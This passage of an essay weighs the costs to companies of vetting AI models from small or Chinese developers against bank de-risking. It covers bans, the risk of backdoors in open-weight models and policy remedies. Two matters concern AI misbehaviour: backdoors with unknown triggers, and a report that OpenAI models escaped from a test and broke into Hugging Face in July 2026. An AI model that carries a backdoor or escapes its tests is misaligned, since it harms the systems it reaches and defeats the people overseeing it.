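The exporters in Hungary and Turkey did much worse than the American borrowers, probably because they had fewer alternatives. American borrowers who lost a small bank could often go to a large one nearby that wanted to expand. Few banks offer correspondent services, so an exporter whose bank lost access to those services might not find another bank that had them. If companies stopped using small AI developers, the damage would likewise depend on whether a large developer's model could do the same job.

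### The same sums for AI models

In the hospital example, an enhanced check took 80 hours, 25 of them spent tracing the model's origin. The company would have to do most of the other work, such as testing the agent and limiting its access, whichever model it chose. If an hour costs $100, tracing the origin costs $2,500.

Suppose a small developer's fine-tuned model would save the company $1,500 compared with a large developer's model. If the company already uses the large developer's model in nine other projects, it can spread the $2,500 cost of a strict check over ten projects, at $250 each. It would use the small developer's model only once, so that project would bear the full $2,500. The extra $2,250 for checking would exceed the $1,500 saving, so the company would reject the small developer's model without finding anything wrong with it. With a light check, where somebody just writes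 down the stated base model, the company would still choose the small developer's model.

Answering customers' checks could also take small developers a lot of time. If 200 customers each sent a different questionnaire that took three hours to answer, the developer would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. A large developer has staff for this. A hobbyist would probably ignore the questionnaires, and a company following the tiered scheme might then record the model's base as unknown.

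Fear of blame would make the problem worse. Nobody is likely to criticise a security lead for approving a famous company's model, even if it later turns out to have a flaw, but a lead who approved an unknown developer's model would have much more explaining to do.

The cheapest policy, refusing all open-weight derivatives, would also exclude the models that companies can check best. Engineers can compare a derivative's weights with those of its supposed parent, but for a closed model they mostly have to trust the developer. A company with this policy would therefore rely more on developers' reputations than on evidence. It would also depend on a handful of suppliers, so one flaw could affect more of its products at once.

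Being refused matters less for a model developer than for a bank customer. A business can hardly trade without a bank account, but a developer whose model one company refuses can offer it to others. The company would also lose little by using a large developer's model for common tasks, such as summarising emails. It would lose more if it needed a specialised model, such as one tuned for a minority language, because large developers may not offer one.

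### Bans on Chinese models so far

Early bans mostly targeted DeepSeek's chatbot service. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked it, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's products from government devices. Some companies treated the app and the model differently. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American senators that employees weren't allowed to use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft was already offering customers a DeepSeek model on its own servers. That distinction makes sense if the main worry is where the data goes.

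A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and listings would be "on the table". By mid-October, the government had still not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

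In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule limits how Chinese developers train their models but doesn't stop American companies from using those models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on Chinese developers. If these measures work, deployers may eventually have fewer good Chinese models to choose from, even without a ban. The bans recommended by the two House committees would go furthest, but Congress hasn't adopted them.

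There seem to be no good data on how many companies have stopped using Chinese models. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were gaining more users abroad in July, and August figures from the routing service OpenRouter also suggest growing use. But such data wouldn't include a company that quietly replaced a Chinese model on its own servers. A sudden ban would be expensive for firms like DoorDash that would need months to replace some of their models.

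### Is it worth banning one country's models?

The best argument for a ban is that engineers can't reliably find a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of a backdoor may be too much. Suppose the chance that somebody uses a backdoor in a Chinese model is one in 10,000 each year. For an electricity company whose AI agent could cause a $2 billion blackout, that risk costs $200,000 a year on average. If the model saves $50,000 a year, the company should refuse it. For a furniture shop whose assistant could cause at most $500,000 of damage, the same risk costs $50 a year, so the shop should accept the model if it saves $20,000. Nobody knows the real probability, but because the possible damage varies so much, a ban on critical uses makes more sense than a ban on everything.

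A country could also cut off access to its models. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A company would keep any weights it had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

Uren argues against an outright American ban. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper, companies can run them on their own hardware, and they have proved useful in cybersecurity. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The leading American models' safeguards hindered the work because the investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' developers couldn't tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines, and the model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events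 in hours instead of the usual days. One incident doesn't prove that companies generally need Chinese models, but a blanket ban would have removed the one Hugging Face used.

Some supporters of a ban also have a commercial interest in one. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

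A ban would also give developers a reason to hide their base models. If buyers refused every model with a Chinese base, developers who openly name one, as NVIDIA does, would lose sales they might have kept by staying quiet. So the electricity company would still need to trace where its models came from, and it would probably get less truthful answers.

### What banks and governments have tried

Governments have tried several ways to stop banks from dropping honest customers. Some lower the cost of checking a customer or the expected fine, while others make it harder to refuse customers. The difference matters because a bank that loses money on a customer has a reason to look for ways around any rule that forces it to keep them.

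In 2025, FATF told countries to encourage simplified checks for low-risk customers, but it is too early to know whether banks have responded. India had earlier let people open basic accounts with fewer documents and tight limits on their use. The share of adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017, according to World Bank surveys. Lighter checks may not explain all of that rise, because India also introduced a national digital identity system and ran a huge campaign to open accounts. Many of the new accounts also lay unused. Lighter checks help the money-transfer firm only if the bank agrees that it is low-risk.

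Lighter checks on AI models would help small developers most in low-harm uses, where a company could accept a model after an hour of checking. A supervisor or auditor would have to tell companies plainly that the lighter check was enough. Otherwise cautious staff would probably do the standard check anyway, or avoid the model.

New British rules make banks give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before they close an account, so banks have to judge each case. According to HM Treasury's *Basic bank accounts*, the rules cover contracts made from 28 April 2026. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* adds that banks can decide whether to apply them to older contracts, and that the notice period doesn't apply if a bank suspects crime. The rules are too new for anyone to know their effect.

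Suppose the bank in the earlier example had to spend $500 explaining why it was closing the money-transfer firm's account. It would still close the account, since it would rather pay $500 once than lose $3,000 every year. The duty would mainly help customers whom the bank had misjudged, since they could correct the mistake or find another bank before the account closed.

A company could adopt a similar rule for AI models with little effort. Staff who refused a model would have to write down a reason specific to that model, such as a failed test or a base model the developer wouldn't name. "Small developer" or "open-weight derivative" wouldn't be enough. The records would also show whether the company was refusing whole groups without admitting it. British MPs found this hard to check in banking, where only three lenders included "risk appetite" among their criteria for closing business accounts,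 according to Leasing Life.

A safe harbour protects a firm from punishment if it has followed certain steps. In the example, a safe harbour that cut the expected fine from $5,000 to $500 would let the bank make $1,500 a year on the money-transfer firm, so it could afford to keep it as a customer. American cannabis businesses provide a partial test. Cannabis remained illegal under federal law, but in 2014 FinCEN published guidance on how banks could serve businesses that were legal in their own state. The number of banks and credit unions reporting such customers rose from about 50 that spring to more than 600 in 2019. The guidance didn't promise immunity, and more states legalised cannabis in the meantime, so it doesn't explain the whole increase.

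Government reassurance doesn't always persuade banks to handle legitimate payments. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the US Treasury issued licences that allowed aid payments, but charities continued to report that banks were blocking or delaying them. A bank could still worry about bad publicity, or decide that the payments were too small to be worth the trouble.

There is less need for a safe harbour in AI now, because most companies face no fine for failing to trace a base model. If governments introduce a duty to check, they should write the safe harbour at the same time, so that a company that did the checks for the right tier and kept its evidence isn't punished for a base model the developer hid. The protection would have to depend on how well the checks worked when tested, or companies would do just enough paperwork to qualify. It also couldn't protect a company from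 damage a backdoor does to its own systems.

Smets points out that each bank that handles an international payment repeats much the same checks. In Project Mandala, the Bank for International Settlements is testing a system in which the sender's bank checks a payment once and produces a proof that the other banks can verify. So far it has tried this for sanctions and for rules on moving capital across borders. Pacific island states are also working together to keep their remaining correspondent banks. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* describes the number left as unsustainably low.

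SWIFT's registry was well established by 2019, yet the number of links between banks fell in every region in each of the next three years. The registry may have slowed the decline. But sharing documents lowers only one of the costs of keeping a link, and a bank that fears a large fine may still end it.

Shared checks look more promising for small AI developers. If 20 companies split the $2,500 cost of tracing a fine-tuned model's origin, each would pay $125, less than the $250 per project for the large developer's model. A small developer could also publish one standard record of its base models, training data and licences instead of answering 200 questionnaires. Somebody would have to organise this, and large developers have little reason to pay for it, since they gain customers when small ones drop out. A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face would be a better organiser, because it depends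 on small developers continuing to publish there.
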